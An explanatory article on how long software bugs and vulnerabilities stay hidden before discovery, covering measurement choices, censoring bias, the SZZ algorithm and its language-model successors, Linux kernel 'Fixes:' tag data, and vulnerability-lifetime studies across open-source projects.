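# How long software defects and vulnerabilities stay hidden before discovery

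## What a hidden lifetime is and why measured lifetimes mislead

A software defect, or bug, is an error in a program's code. Its hidden lifetime is the time from when it enters the code to when someone discovers it. This can be a few hours or, even in widely used software, decades. Researchers estimate hidden lifetimes mainly from open-source projects, which publish their code and a dated record of every change. They study the subject partly because people tend to trust a program that has run for years without trouble, and it helps to know how much can go unnoticed in that time. The same question now arises for code written by AI systems, most of which has only a short track record.

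Published average and median lifetimes range from about a month to nearly seven years. Much of that spread comes from how studies measure lifetimes rather than from the software. Studies start and stop the clock at different events, and they have trouble accounting for defects that nobody has found yet.

### One invented defect

A hypothetical photo-album program has room for captions of up to 64 characters. On 3 March 2015 a programmer adds a feature for importing captions, forgets to check their length, and saves the work as a commit, which is one recorded change to a codebase, with its author and date. The program contains a defect from that day, but nothing goes wrong until June 2018, when a user imports a caption that is too long. The text overruns its space in memory, and the program crashes. The crash is a failure, which means that a running program does the wrong thing because something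 triggered a defect. The user shortens the caption and tells nobody.

In May 2020 an attacker notices the missing check and works out that a specially built caption makes the program run the attacker's own commands. The defect is therefore also a vulnerability, meaning that an attacker can use it to break the program's security. It is also a zero-day, because the program's maker does not know about it and has not patched it. On 10 January 2023 a security researcher finds the same flaw and reports it. The maker commits a fix on 31 January and announces the flaw on 14 February under a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Most bugs never get a CVE number, because the CVE Program's *Terminology* reserves them for flaws whose exploitation harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Users install the fix over the following year, and some never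 do.

The attacker discovered this defect five years and two months after it was introduced, and the researcher reported it after seven years and ten months. Someone with only the public code history would count from the commit that introduced the defect to the commit that fixed it and get seven years and eleven months. Lifetimes are usually measured this way, with the fix date standing in for the discovery date. Here that overstates the time until the maker learned of the flaw by three weeks, and the time until anyone did by nearly three years.

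### Which dates researchers can see

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, tried to reconstruct such timelines from open records for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of attacks. They could date public disclosure for 98% of them but a patch for only 15.7%, and they could not find the day the maker received a report for any. They also could not determine when each vulnerability was introduced, because the records list affected versions without dates, or when each organisation installed a fix, because that information is not public. The records contained 362 discovery dates. All but one came from Red Hat, a Linux distributor, and gave the day Red Hat learned of the problem; 192 of them fell after public disclosure.

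Researchers therefore measure whatever interval their data allow. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) uses the version histories of 11 open-source projects to measure the time from the commit that introduced a vulnerability to the commit that fixed it. Most of the introduction dates had to be estimated by tracing lines near the fix back to earlier commits, the idea behind the SZZ algorithm. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) measures the same interval for bugs of every kind in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Kernel developers often name the commit that introduced a bug when they fix it.

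Discovery dates are available where someone kept private notes. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained the records of a group that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. They measured from when the group found a flaw to when it became public. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, had no such notes and consider the true discovery date generally impossible to determine. They measured from the earliest copy of each attack they could find in download records from 11 million computers. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, measured only from the first public mention of a vulnerability.

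| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Introducing commit | Fixing commit | Mean 4.1 years, median 3.0 |
| Qu | Introducing commit | Fixing commit | Mean 2.1 years, median 0.7 |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private discovery | Public disclosure | Mean 6.9 years, median 5.1 |
| Bilge and Dumitras | First recorded attack | Public disclosure | Mean 312 days |
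| Przymus and colleagues | First public mention | Last fixing commit | Median 34 days |

The 6.9-year and 4.1-year averages measure different quantities. For the photo-album program, the period measured in the 6.9-year study would start in May 2020, when the defect was already five years old. The two averages also can't be added together, because the first comes from flaws that professionals judged worth exploiting and the second from catalogued flaws in 11 projects. The 34-day figure measures how fast projects repair a known problem, and it includes only repairs made within a year of publication.

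*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of cryptographic libraries, measures a vulnerability's lifetime from the release of the first affected version rather than from when the flaw entered the code, because attackers can do little with code that nobody runs yet. In principle the lifetime ends when a user installs the patch, but the study has to use the patch's release instead, so its figures are lower bounds.

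### Defects that nobody has found yet

These studies date only bugs that somebody found, so they omit defects still undiscovered when the study ends. This gap is called censoring, and its effect is larger than one might guess.

Suppose a team writes a large body of code on a single day, and the true hidden lifetimes of its defects follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 years. "Exponential" means that the discovery rate, the chance per unit of time that someone finds a still-hidden defect, never changes. Here it is one quarter per year. (Alexopoulos and colleagues found that an exponential curve with a mean of about 4 years fits their data well up to some 5,000 days, so the numbers are not outlandish.) The share of defects found by year t is then 1 − e^(−t/4). A researcher who watches the code for its first 2 years sees

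1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39,

or 39% of the defects. The mean lifetime of those 39% is

4 − 2 × e^(−0.5) / (1 − e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.9 years.

The researcher would report that bugs in this code surface after eleven months on average. The arithmetic is right, and the answer is too low by a factor of more than four, because the other 61% of the defects are still in the code. Longer watching helps, but slowly:

| Years watched | Share of defects found | Mean lifetime of those found |
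|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0.5 years |
| 2 | 39% | 0.9 years |
| 4 | 63% | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 92% | 3.1 years |
| 20 | 99% | 3.9 years |

The researcher can detect and correct this problem only with outside knowledge. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they estimate how long an illness takes to kill from patients who have already died of it, and Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) explain in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* why the data alone cannot solve it. Lifetimes observed within a two-year window do not show what share of lifetimes exceed two years, because the found bugs would have the same pattern of lifetimes whether they were 39% of all defects, all of them, or one in a thousand. Fitting an exponential curve gives an estimate only by assuming that later years follow the curve, and a good fit to the first two years is no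 evidence that they do.

Allowing for cases that had not yet shown symptoms raised an early estimate of the time between COVID-19 infection and symptoms from 3.49 to 4.69 days, according to *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024).

Nobody has a list of undiscovered bugs, a situation statisticians call right truncation. They use "censoring" for the easier case, in which the unfinished observations are at least listed. Ablon and Bogart had the easier case because they knew which exploits in their collection were still secret and could count them as survivors.

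The Linux figures show how this effect can look like progress. Bugs introduced in 2014 took 3.9 years to find on average, and bugs introduced in 2022 took 0.8. Qu points out that a 2022 bug cannot have a ten-year lifetime yet, and prefers to compare the share found within one year, which rose from 31% to 69%. That measure is better but still biased, because it is a share of only the bugs found so far. In the worked example, 56% of the bugs known after two years of observation had been found within their first year. After ten years, the figure is 24%, even though people find bugs as quickly as before. Some of the Linux improvement is probably real, given the new testing tools that arrived in those years, but the percentages overstate it.

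### Old bugs in a recent sample

Measured lifetimes can also be biased upward. Qu first looked only at the 9,876 fixes from 2025 and found a mean lifetime of 2.8 years. The full record since 2005, which covers 125,183 bugs, gave a mean of 2.1 years. Bugs older than five years made up 19.4% of the 2025 sample and 13.5% of the full record.

As an extreme case, suppose a team writes code at a steady pace for ten years and then stops, and true lifetimes again average 4 years. Bugs fixed around the twenty-year mark are all at least ten years old and average about 13 years, because the shorter-lived bugs have already been fixed. In a fast-growing project, new bugs make up more of the sample and lower the average instead. Charniga and colleagues describe both distortions in epidemics, where cases grouped by their end date look too short while the epidemic grows and too long while it declines. A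 new search tool can also raise the average for a while by finding a backlog of old bugs.

Qu treats the 2025 figure as the biased one, but the full record is also biased because it begins in 2005, when Linux moved to its present version-control system. A bug fixed in 2008 could therefore show a lifetime of at most three years. The true mean may well lie above both figures.

### Mean and median

If nine bugs each take six months to find and the tenth takes twenty years, the median lifetime is six months and the mean is nearly two and a half years. Both are correct, but only the median describes the typical bug, because the twenty-year bug accounts for most of the mean.

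Real data have this lopsided shape. In an exponential distribution, the median is about 69% of the mean, and 63% of defects surface before the mean lifetime. The vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied are close to that, with a median 72% of the mean. In the Linux bug data, the median is only a third of the mean, so a small group of very old bugs accounts for much more of the total lifetime. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy mention an even more lopsided case, the time until somebody publishes attack code for a vulnerability, which has a median of 2 days and a mean of 91.

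The mean is also harder to estimate than the median when some cases are unfinished. Ablon and Bogart could read the median directly from their data, at the point where half the exploits had become public. The mean also depends on the lifetimes of exploits that were still secret, so they had to extend the curve with a mathematical model. But the median is also misleading when undiscovered bugs are missing from the data. In the two-year example, the found defects have a median lifetime of 0.9 years, while the true median is 2.8 years.

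### What keeps a defect hidden

A defect stays hidden because its trigger is rare, because nobody looks for it, or because the people who look use a method that cannot detect it. Often more than one of these applies.

A defect that is triggered only under rare conditions can stay in a program for years without causing a failure. One bug in the Linux kernel's network-filtering code lasted from August 2006 to August 2025. To reproduce it, a developer had to run a particular test script in a loop for about twenty minutes, and according to Qu the machine also had to be short of memory. In the same data, race conditions, errors that appear only when two operations happen to overlap in the wrong order, took 5.1 years to find on average, compared with 2.2 years for null-pointer errors, in which a program tries to use a memory address that isn't valid.

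It is harder to show that bugs stay hidden because few people look for them, but differences between parts of the kernel suggest this. Bugs in the drivers for CAN bus, a niche communication protocol, lasted 4.2 years on average, compared with 1.4 years for bugs in graphics code. Qu suspects that the CAN bus drivers are tested less. When reports of new vulnerabilities in a program decline, the program may have fewer left to find, or people may have stopped looking. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite earlier research in which reduced searching could explain such declines.

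Even a determined search finds only the defects its method can detect. Fuzzing is automated testing that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. It can easily miss a defect that leaks a little memory and causes no crash for months, and it has difficulty testing code that responds only after the right sequence of messages. A fuzzer called syzkaller found a batch of vulnerabilities in the kernel's USB drivers in 2017 and another in 2019. Peng and Payer then built a fuzzer that imitates USB devices and found more in kernel versions that had already been fuzzed extensively. Two of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities with reliable dates in the data of Alexopoulos and colleagues were USB driver flaws that syzkaller eventually found, each after more than 13 years in the code.

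## The Linux kernel: dating bugs from version history

To measure how long a bug stayed hidden, a researcher needs the date of the commit that introduced it. Fixes are fairly easy to find because programmers usually mention them in commit messages, but the commits that introduce bugs aren't labelled that way. Most studies therefore work backwards from the fix with the SZZ algorithm, named after the initials of its three inventors. Since late 2013, however, Linux kernel developers have routinely named the commit that introduced the bug in the fix itself. This gives researchers a very large collection of bugs that they can date without SZZ and use to test its accuracy.

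### How the SZZ algorithm works

Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller developed the four-step method on the open-source projects Eclipse and Mozilla in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (2005).

1. Find the fixing commits. The program searches commit messages for bug numbers and words such as "fixed", and checks them against the project's database of bug reports.
2. List the lines that the fix changed or deleted.
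3. Trace each of those lines to the last commit that touched it before the fix. In Git, the version-control system that Linux uses, the command for this is `git blame`.
4. Filter the candidates. A commit made after someone reported the bug normally can't have caused it, so the program drops it. The original method keeps such a commit if it was an earlier attempt at a fix or if it is a plausible cause of some other bug.

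Suppose an online shop takes 8 euros off any order of ten items or more. Just before a fix in March 2021, its code looks like this:

| Line | Code | Last changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `total = quantity * price` | 4 May 2016 |
| 2 | `if quantity > 10:` | 4 May 2016 |
| 3 | `    total = total - 8` | 12 September 2018 |
| 4 | `print("Totl:", total)` | 9 March 2021 |

Line 2 has been wrong from the start, because it excludes orders of exactly ten. The 2018 commit only raised the discount from 5 euros to 8. On 2 March 2021 a customer reports the missing discount, which becomes bug 311. A week later somebody rewords line 4 and introduces a spelling mistake. On 15 March a programmer commits "Fixed bug 311", which corrects line 2, replaces the 8 in line 3 with a named constant, and fixes the spelling in line 4.

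SZZ identifies the fix by its commit message and traces lines 2, 3 and 4 to commits from May 2016, September 2018 and 9 March 2021. It discards the 2021 commit because it came after the bug report. The 2016 commit introduced the bug, which gives a lifetime of four years and ten months. But SZZ cannot distinguish it from the 2018 commit, which would give a lifetime of two and a half years.

### Where the tracing fails

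The false candidate appeared because the fix did several things at once. Cosmetic edits cause a different error, which makes a bug look younger than it is. If someone had re-indented line 2 in June 2020, `git blame` would have stopped there, and the bug would seem to have lasted nine months. Moving code can have the same effect. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes a kernel commit that moved a few functions to another part of a file. One of Git's history commands treats that move as the origin of the lines.

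When a fix only adds lines, SZZ has nothing to trace. The photo-album program described earlier lacked a length check, and a fix that only inserted one would leave no old line to follow. Lyu and colleagues compared the bug origins SZZ found with those the developers named for 76,046 kernel fixes, and found that 17.5% only added lines. In an earlier count in Apache projects, the median was 7.6%.

Other bugs arise when a change elsewhere breaks a file that was previously correct. In one kernel case, a developer changed a constant that several files shared, so that each file now had to convert its units, but missed one of them. The fix was made in the missed file, whose own history did not contain the mistake. SZZ failed for 7.2% of the fixes because the commit that introduced the bug was in the history of other files. For another 4.1%, that commit had changed the right line, but someone had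 since edited the line again.

### How often SZZ finds the right commit

The 2005 paper did not measure how accurately its method identified the commits that introduced bugs. Śliwerski and colleagues inspected some of the links between fixes and bug reports by hand, but had no verified list of those commits to compare with their results. Later researchers mostly tested their improvements on a few hundred bugs that they had judged themselves, although they were not developers of the software.

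Precision is the share of commits flagged by the algorithm that actually introduced a bug, and recall is the share of bug-introducing commits that the algorithm flags. In the shop example, precision is 50% and recall is 100%. Researchers often combine them into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here.

On the kernel fixes, the original SZZ had a precision of 42% and a recall of 58%. R-SZZ, a variant that keeps only the most recent candidate commit, raised precision to 59% but lowered recall to 45%. Filtering out cosmetic edits did not help. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLM4SZZ* that many kernel fixes concern only comments or configuration, which the filter discards.

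Tang and colleagues added a language model that reads the fix and its message, identifies the cause, picks suspicious lines and checks candidate commits for one where the bug is present afterwards but absent before. If the model can't assess a bug, the program falls back on ranking suspicious lines. On a sample of 1,500 kernel fixes, its precision was 63%, against 45% for the original SZZ, but its recall was slightly lower, at 55% against 58%. *CommitShield* (2025) describes a different language-model tool that scored 15% to 27% higher on F1 than other algorithms at dating vulnerabilities.

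The larger gains came in 2026, when researchers let models search the history. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can look beyond the lines and files changed by the fix. It found the commit that introduced the bug for 64% of kernel fixes that only add lines and for 43% of bugs introduced in other files. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) used a simpler design, in which a model searched the history of every file the fix touched. The model picked short strings from the fix, such as a function name, and looked for earlier commits containing them. Its F1 score on 200 kernel fixes was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the original SZZ.

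Risse and Böhme also tested 100 fixes made after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The best configuration scored 0.86. In their main configuration, the model got 13 of the 100 wrong. In four of those, the bug came from a commit to a file that the fix had not touched, and in three, the developers' own answer was questionable.

Many vulnerabilities date from the first version of the code, so a variant called V-SZZ follows each line that a fix deletes back to its first appearance. In *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe D-SZZ, which identifies the variable that a fix checks or corrects and traces the older code that uses it. D-SZZ therefore also works when the fix only adds a check. They tested it on 557 recent vulnerabilities from 205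 projects, after dating each vulnerability by hand.

| Method | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 76,046 kernel fixes | 42% | 58% |
| R-SZZ | 76,046 kernel fixes | 59% | 45% |
| LLM4SZZ | 1,500 kernel fixes | 63% | 55% |
| AgentSZZ | 1,500 kernel fixes | 79% | 71% |
| Risse and Böhme's simpler agent | 200 kernel fixes | 82% | 81% |
| Original SZZ | 557 vulnerabilities | 18% | 42% |
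| V-SZZ | 557 vulnerabilities | 24% | 59% |
| D-SZZ | 557 vulnerabilities | 29% | 73% |

D-SZZ found most of the bug-introducing commits, but for each one it also flagged more than two commits that had not introduced the bug. The kernel scores may also overstate how well language models can find these commits. LLMBisect, one such tool, had an F1 score of 0.66 on kernel fixes but only 0.37 on the 557 vulnerabilities. Qi and colleagues point to the kernel's unusually detailed commit messages, which in their test still contained the identifier of the bug-introducing commit. The two 2026 agent studies removed those identifiers, but their tools still did worse on Apache projects than on the kernel.

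For lifetimes, the direction of the errors matters as much as their number. In 35 of the 50 AgentSZZ errors that its developers examined, the tool chose a plausible commit close to the true origin or later in the same chain of changes. Choosing a commit that is too late makes the lifetime too short. The tool also gave high confidence ratings to 40 of the 50, so these ratings are little help in finding the wrong dates.

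Many misses are small, though. In the text editor Vim, D-SZZ's F1 score was 0.76 for finding the exact commit and 0.95 for finding the affected versions, because neighbouring commits often ship in the same version. Taking the introduction date from a public catalogue would be riskier. Qi and colleagues found that 85% of the entries they compared in the US National Vulnerability Database dated the start of a vulnerability too early, in one case by almost 27 years.

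### The "Fixes:" tag

The person who fixes a Linux kernel bug has usually worked out which commit introduced it, so developers don't have to trace it separately. The fixer adds a line to the commit message with "Fixes:", the first 12 characters of the earlier commit's identifier, and its title. Qu (2026), in *Who Writes the Bugs?*, credits the convention to the kernel developer Dan Carpenter. Developers settled on the strict format in October 2013. They wrote fewer than 200 of these tags that year, and have written 11,000 to 13,000 a year since 2019.

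Other developers review the tags along with the rest of the commit, but some tags are still wrong or debatable. Lyu and colleagues checked a random sample of 383 tags and found that about four in five clearly identified the commit that caused the bug. Some of the others pointed to a commit that had added a feature without introducing the bug, or to an earlier partial fix. The researchers did not know enough about the kernel to judge about 7% of the sample.

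A larger problem is that many fixes have no tag. Qu counted about 448,000 kernel commits that mention "fix" in some form, and only 28% of them had a proper tag. Not every such commit repairs a bug, so the share of actual bug fixes with a tag is probably higher. Nearly all fixes from before October 2013 lack one. Qu's data also leave out repairs that exist only in older, separately maintained kernel versions or in companies' own copies of Linux. They also miss bugs that disappear when a programmer rewrites the surrounding code without noticing the error.

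Developers also catch some bugs in a testing version before the code reaches the main kernel. According to a reader in LWN's *Comments on "Development statistics for 6.17"* (2025), many kernel teams now fold such a fix into the original commit, which leaves no trace of the bug. The networking team does not do this, and it began to insist on tags earlier than other teams. Comparisons between parts of the kernel therefore partly reflect how each team records its fixes.

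### What the tagged bugs show

Qu's full record covers every tag in the kernel's Git history up to 6 January 2026. Of its 125,183 entries, 123,696 had usable dates. The bugs had a mean lifetime of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7. Developers fixed 57% of them within a year and 86.5% within five years, while 4.2% lasted more than ten.

The longest-lived bug lasted 20.7 years. It was a buffer overflow, an error that writes past the end of a reserved area of memory, in code for managing network devices. This is the longest lifetime the data could contain because the Git history begins on 16 April 2005, so the bug may well be older.

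Qu repeatedly calls these records "vulnerabilities", but most of them are not. The tag marks bugs of every kind, including build errors and compiler warnings. It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average*, a news report on the study, warns readers about the difference. Only 158 of the records carry a CVE number, which surely undercounts the vulnerabilities, since the same report mentions that the kernel received 160 CVE numbers in a single day. Still, the 2.1-year average describes ordinary bugs and doesn't measure how long attackers have to exploit a typical kernel vulnerability.

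In Qu's earlier sample of fixes from 2025, where a backlog of old bugs raised the mean to 2.8 years, the median was 1.0 and 6.6% of the bugs had lasted more than ten years. The size of the backlog effect varies across the kernel:

| Part of the kernel | Mean, 2025 fixes | Mean, full record |
|---|---|---|
| Networking | 5.2 years | 2.9 years |
| File systems | 3.8 years | 2.6 years |
| Network device drivers | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |
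| Graphics | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |

Networking bugs last about twice as long as graphics bugs in the full record, and almost four times as long in the 2025 data alone. Networking developers keep early fixes as separate commits, which should, if anything, lower the average lifetime of networking bugs, so differences in how developers commit fixes probably don't explain the twofold gap.

BPF, which lets users run small programs inside the kernel, is at the opposite extreme from the CAN bus drivers. Its bugs lasted 1.1 years on average. Qu attributes the short lifetimes in BPF and graphics to heavy automated testing. The age of the code may also matter. Most of today's BPF code dates from 2014 or later, so its bugs have had less time to stay hidden.

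In the follow-up, Qu compared bugs by who fixed them. Bugs fixed by the programmer who introduced them, which made up 30% of cases, had an average lifetime of 0.88 years, compared with 2.59 years for bugs fixed by someone else. Qu concludes that developers should keep responsibility for their code. That sounds sensible, but the figures don't establish it, because programmers move to other projects. A bug that surfaces after ten years is likely to need another person to fix it, however carefully its author watched the code before leaving.

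A similar problem affects Qu's finding that 117 "super-reviewers" catch bugs 47% faster than average. To qualify, a reviewer's average time to catch a bug must be at least 20% below the global average, so some of the difference follows from the definition. Two of the fastest also work mainly on graphics code, where bugs are short-lived anyway.

### Whether bugs surface faster now

The share of bugs found within a year was zero for those introduced in 2010, 31% for 2014, 54% for 2018 and 69% for 2022. Qu calls the rise real progress and credits it partly to syzkaller, which was released in 2015, and to an increase in reviewers.

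The zero for 2010 is an artefact. A 2011 fix for a bug introduced in 2010 almost certainly has no tag, because the convention did not exist yet. A 2010 bug generally had to survive until late 2013 to enter the data, which also helps to explain why the 2010 bugs have an average lifetime of 9.9 years. The 2014 figure has a milder form of the same problem because tags were still spreading, so a quick fix for a 2014 bug was less likely to have one than a fix made five years later.

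The comparison between 2018 and 2022 is fairer because tagging had nearly levelled off by then, but it still suffers from censoring. When Qu collected the data, the 2018 bugs had been introduced about seven and a half years earlier and the 2022 bugs about three and a half years earlier. The 2022 group was therefore missing more of the bugs that take long to find, which inflates its share of bugs found quickly.

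A rough correction is possible. Interpolating between the percentages in the full record suggests that about 80% of its bugs surfaced within three and a half years and 92% within seven and a half. If bugs from 2022 surfaced at the same speed as bugs from 2018, the expected share found within a year would be

54% × 92 / 80 ≈ 62%.

So about half of the rise from 54% to 69% would have appeared without any improvement. The other seven percentage points may be real, but the full record also has gaps, and the correction could easily be off by several points. There is decent evidence for a modest improvement since 2018, but no evidence for the dramatic improvement that the figures from 2010 onwards suggest.

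Derek Jones's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel*, published on Shape of Code, uses a dataset of 90,760 fixes for kernel versions 3.12 to 6.13. Jones grouped bugs by the version in which they first appeared and counted how many had been fixed by each day after that version's release. He analyzed 53 versions, leaving out the ten newest because their histories were too short.

On average, 42% of the fixes made after a release came within the first 200 days. For versions after 3.14, which dates from early 2014, the rate of recorded fixes was seven times as high as for earlier versions in the first 200 days and three times as high after that. Jones wonders whether more users or more fuzzing caused the increase. The spread of tags would produce the same pattern, because early repairs to the oldest versions mostly happened before tagging was common, while later repairs to those versions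 were more likely to be tagged.

Jones found that after 200 days, the total number of fixes grows in proportion to days^0.34, or roughly the cube root of time. The total therefore doubles each time the number of days increases by a factor of about 7.7. A version with 1,000 fixed bugs after 200 days would have 2,000 after a little over four years. It would reach 4,000 only after 32 years, if the curve held that long, which no kernel data can confirm yet.

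In the exponential pattern in the previous section, the total levels off as the bugs run out. Jones's curve also slows down but has no upper limit, so it gives no estimate of how many bugs remain. Jones suggests that the total may keep growing because people keep using the kernel in new ways, which trigger different mistakes, or because many users run into faults and only a few report them. Choosing between these explanations would require figures on how many people run each version, which Jones doesn't have.

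## Vulnerability lifetimes across many open-source projects

Few projects tag their fixes the way Linux kernel developers do, so researchers studying many projects have to estimate when each vulnerability entered the code. The estimate for a single vulnerability is often wrong by years. Alexopoulos and colleagues showed that the average over many vulnerabilities can still be fairly accurate, and they used such averages to compare 11 projects.

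### Averaging rough dates

Their method, much like SZZ, looks up the commits that last changed the lines a fix removed and the lines next to those it added. It then averages the dates of these commits, giving a commit more weight if more lines lead back to it, rather than trying to pick the one that introduced the vulnerability. For the three lines in the online-shop example, the average date is 28 September 2018, almost two and a half years after the real mistake.

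Errors of that size are normal for this method. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested it on 1,171 vulnerabilities that developers or researchers had already traced by hand, and the errors had a standard deviation of 933 days. Some estimates were too early and others too late, so the errors partly cancel out in an average. The researchers put the margin of error, with 95% confidence, at 395 days for an average over 20 vulnerabilities and 176 days for an average over 100. They set 20 vulnerabilities as the minimum for any average.

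On the hand-traced cases, the method overestimated the mean lifetime by 117 days, or 9%. Averaging cannot remove an error that most of the estimates share, and the margins above do not include it. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) had used the most recent candidate commit, which gives a lower bound. On the same cases, this rule underestimated the mean by 347 days. Its individual errors were only slightly more scattered, so the main advantage of the averaging method is its smaller bias.

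Three quarters of the hand-traced cases came from the Linux kernel, and the rest from the Apache web server and Chromium, the browser Google Chrome is based on. The researchers had no hand-traced cases for the other eight projects. They also left out Linux vulnerabilities that predate the kernel's Git history, so the test provides little evidence of the method's accuracy for very old flaws.

### Lifetimes and code age in 11 projects

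All 11 projects are written mainly in C or C++ and had at least 100 catalogued vulnerabilities. Alexopoulos and colleagues found the fixing commit for 5,914 of the 11,959 vulnerabilities and could give a lifetime for 5,436. The rest may have had different lifetimes, and finding fixes is unreliable. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, ran two automated methods for finding vulnerability fixes on the cryptographic library OpenSSL. The methods agreed on only 16 commits, and each flagged more than 100 that the other missed.

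The mean vulnerability lifetime was 4.1 years overall, but it varied fourfold between projects. It was 2.1 years in Chromium, 3.7 in Firefox, 4.7 in Linux, 7.1 in OpenSSL and 8.7 in tcpdump, a program for inspecting network traffic. Chromium, Firefox and Linux supplied about three quarters of the sample. If every project counts equally, the mean rises to 5.3 years.

Some of this range probably comes from the age of the code, since a vulnerability can't be older than the code it's in. For four projects, the researchers calculated the average time since each line was last changed, for every year. Code age and vulnerability lifetime both rose in Linux, Chromium and the Apache server, and both fell slightly in Firefox. The researchers therefore advise against ranking projects by vulnerability lifetime alone, and suggest comparing the gap between lifetime and code age.

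In all four projects, vulnerabilities were younger when fixed than the average line of code. If people found vulnerabilities equally often in old and new code, the two ages would be about the same, so newer code must account for more than its share of discoveries. Older code may have fewer flaws left, or fewer people may be searching it. Alexopoulos and colleagues favour the first explanation, and the OpenBSD records provide a more direct test of it.

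Across all 11 projects, the average lifetime of the vulnerabilities fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days per year. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports a similar rise in collections of reusable software packages, measuring lifetime from the first vulnerable release to the first repaired one. As code ages, there are more old flaws to find, so the average can rise even if people aren't getting worse at finding them.

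### Reading the exponential curve

An exponential curve with a mean of 1,501 days fits these lifetimes. Under that curve, half the vulnerabilities would be fixed within 1,041 days and 90% within 3,457 days, compared with 1,078 and 3,520 days in the data.

If the discovery rate is constant, as the curve implies, a hidden vulnerability of any age has about a 22% chance of being found and fixed within the next year. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that a project's vulnerabilities are about equally hard to find and that people discover them in random order.

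That is a lot to infer from the shape of a curve, because different histories can produce the same one. Suppose the number of new vulnerabilities in a project has long grown by 10% a year, and the true mean lifetime is 6.8 years. Recent vulnerabilities then make up a large part of those available to find. The ones fixed in any given year follow an exponential curve whose rate is the sum of the discovery rate and the growth rate:

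0.148 + 0.095 = 0.243 per year

This corresponds to a mean of 4.1 years, the same as in a project with no growth and a true mean of 4.1.

The fit also gives no information about vulnerabilities that current methods cannot detect. Suppose a program had 1,000 vulnerabilities that followed the 4.1-year curve and another 1,000 that no existing tool or reviewer could recognise. The discovered ones would fit the curve. After 12 years, a researcher would calculate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities were gone, even though more than half would still be in the code.

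There are signs that such a reserve exists. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) analysed a decade of public vulnerability records to see what had changed as AI systems became able to find flaws. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and reports of severe flaws that had survived for at least ten years in widely used code increased several-fold. An old flaw's chance of discovery can therefore change even when the software doesn't, and a curve fitted to earlier discoveries could not have predicted the increase.

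Ordinary bugs fit the exponential pattern less well. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) describes lifetimes in one collection of Java bugs and one of Python bugs. Many bugs disappeared within a week, but the number that survived for a very long time was higher than the fitted curve predicted. The tagged Linux bugs have a similarly long tail. A mixture of easy and hard bugs would produce this pattern.

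### Why other studies get different figures

Li and Paxson's study and *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, 2022) both covered far more projects than Alexopoulos and colleagues did, and both found much shorter lifetimes. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) found longer ones among vulnerabilities catalogued since February 2024, when the kernel project began issuing its own CVE numbers. The table also includes the 2023 study by Przymus and colleagues, which measured only how long repairs took.

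| Study | Sample | Interval measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 vulnerabilities, 682 projects | Most recent candidate commit to fix | Median 438 days |
| Iannone and colleagues | 3,663 vulnerabilities, 1,096 projects | Last contributing commit to last fix | Median 511 days, mean 948 |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,436 vulnerabilities, 11 projects | Estimated introduction to last fix | Median 1,078 days, mean 1,501 |
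| Przymus, Weiner and colleagues | 6,464 Linux vulnerabilities | Introducing commit to first fix in each supported branch | Median 1,976 days |
| Przymus and colleagues (2023) | 22,700 vulnerabilities, 9,800 projects | First public mention to last fix | Median 34 days |

Li and Paxson's figure is low partly because they wanted a lower bound. But their rule shortened the mean by only 28% on the hand-traced cases, so most of the gap probably comes from the choice of projects. Their 438 days is the median of the projects' medians, and most projects contributed a single vulnerability, so large, old C programs have little effect on it. Even so, a third of the vulnerabilities had lasted more than three years, and one in the login system Kerberos had lasted over 21 years.

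Iannone and colleagues measured each vulnerability's lifetime from the last commit that contributed to it, because they considered the flaw complete only then. In 61% of cases they found more than one contributing commit, and the first came an average of 1,520 days before the last. Measuring from the first would roughly double the mean lifetime, from 948 to about 1,870 days. However, some of those earlier commits probably did not contribute, since only 68% of the ones the researchers checked by hand had done so.

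Developers changed the affected files a median of 9 times while the flaw was there. In the small web server CivetWeb, they changed one file 1,692 times before somebody corrected the two comparisons that caused a vulnerability. The file had over 19,000 lines, so most of those changes were probably unrelated to the faulty lines.

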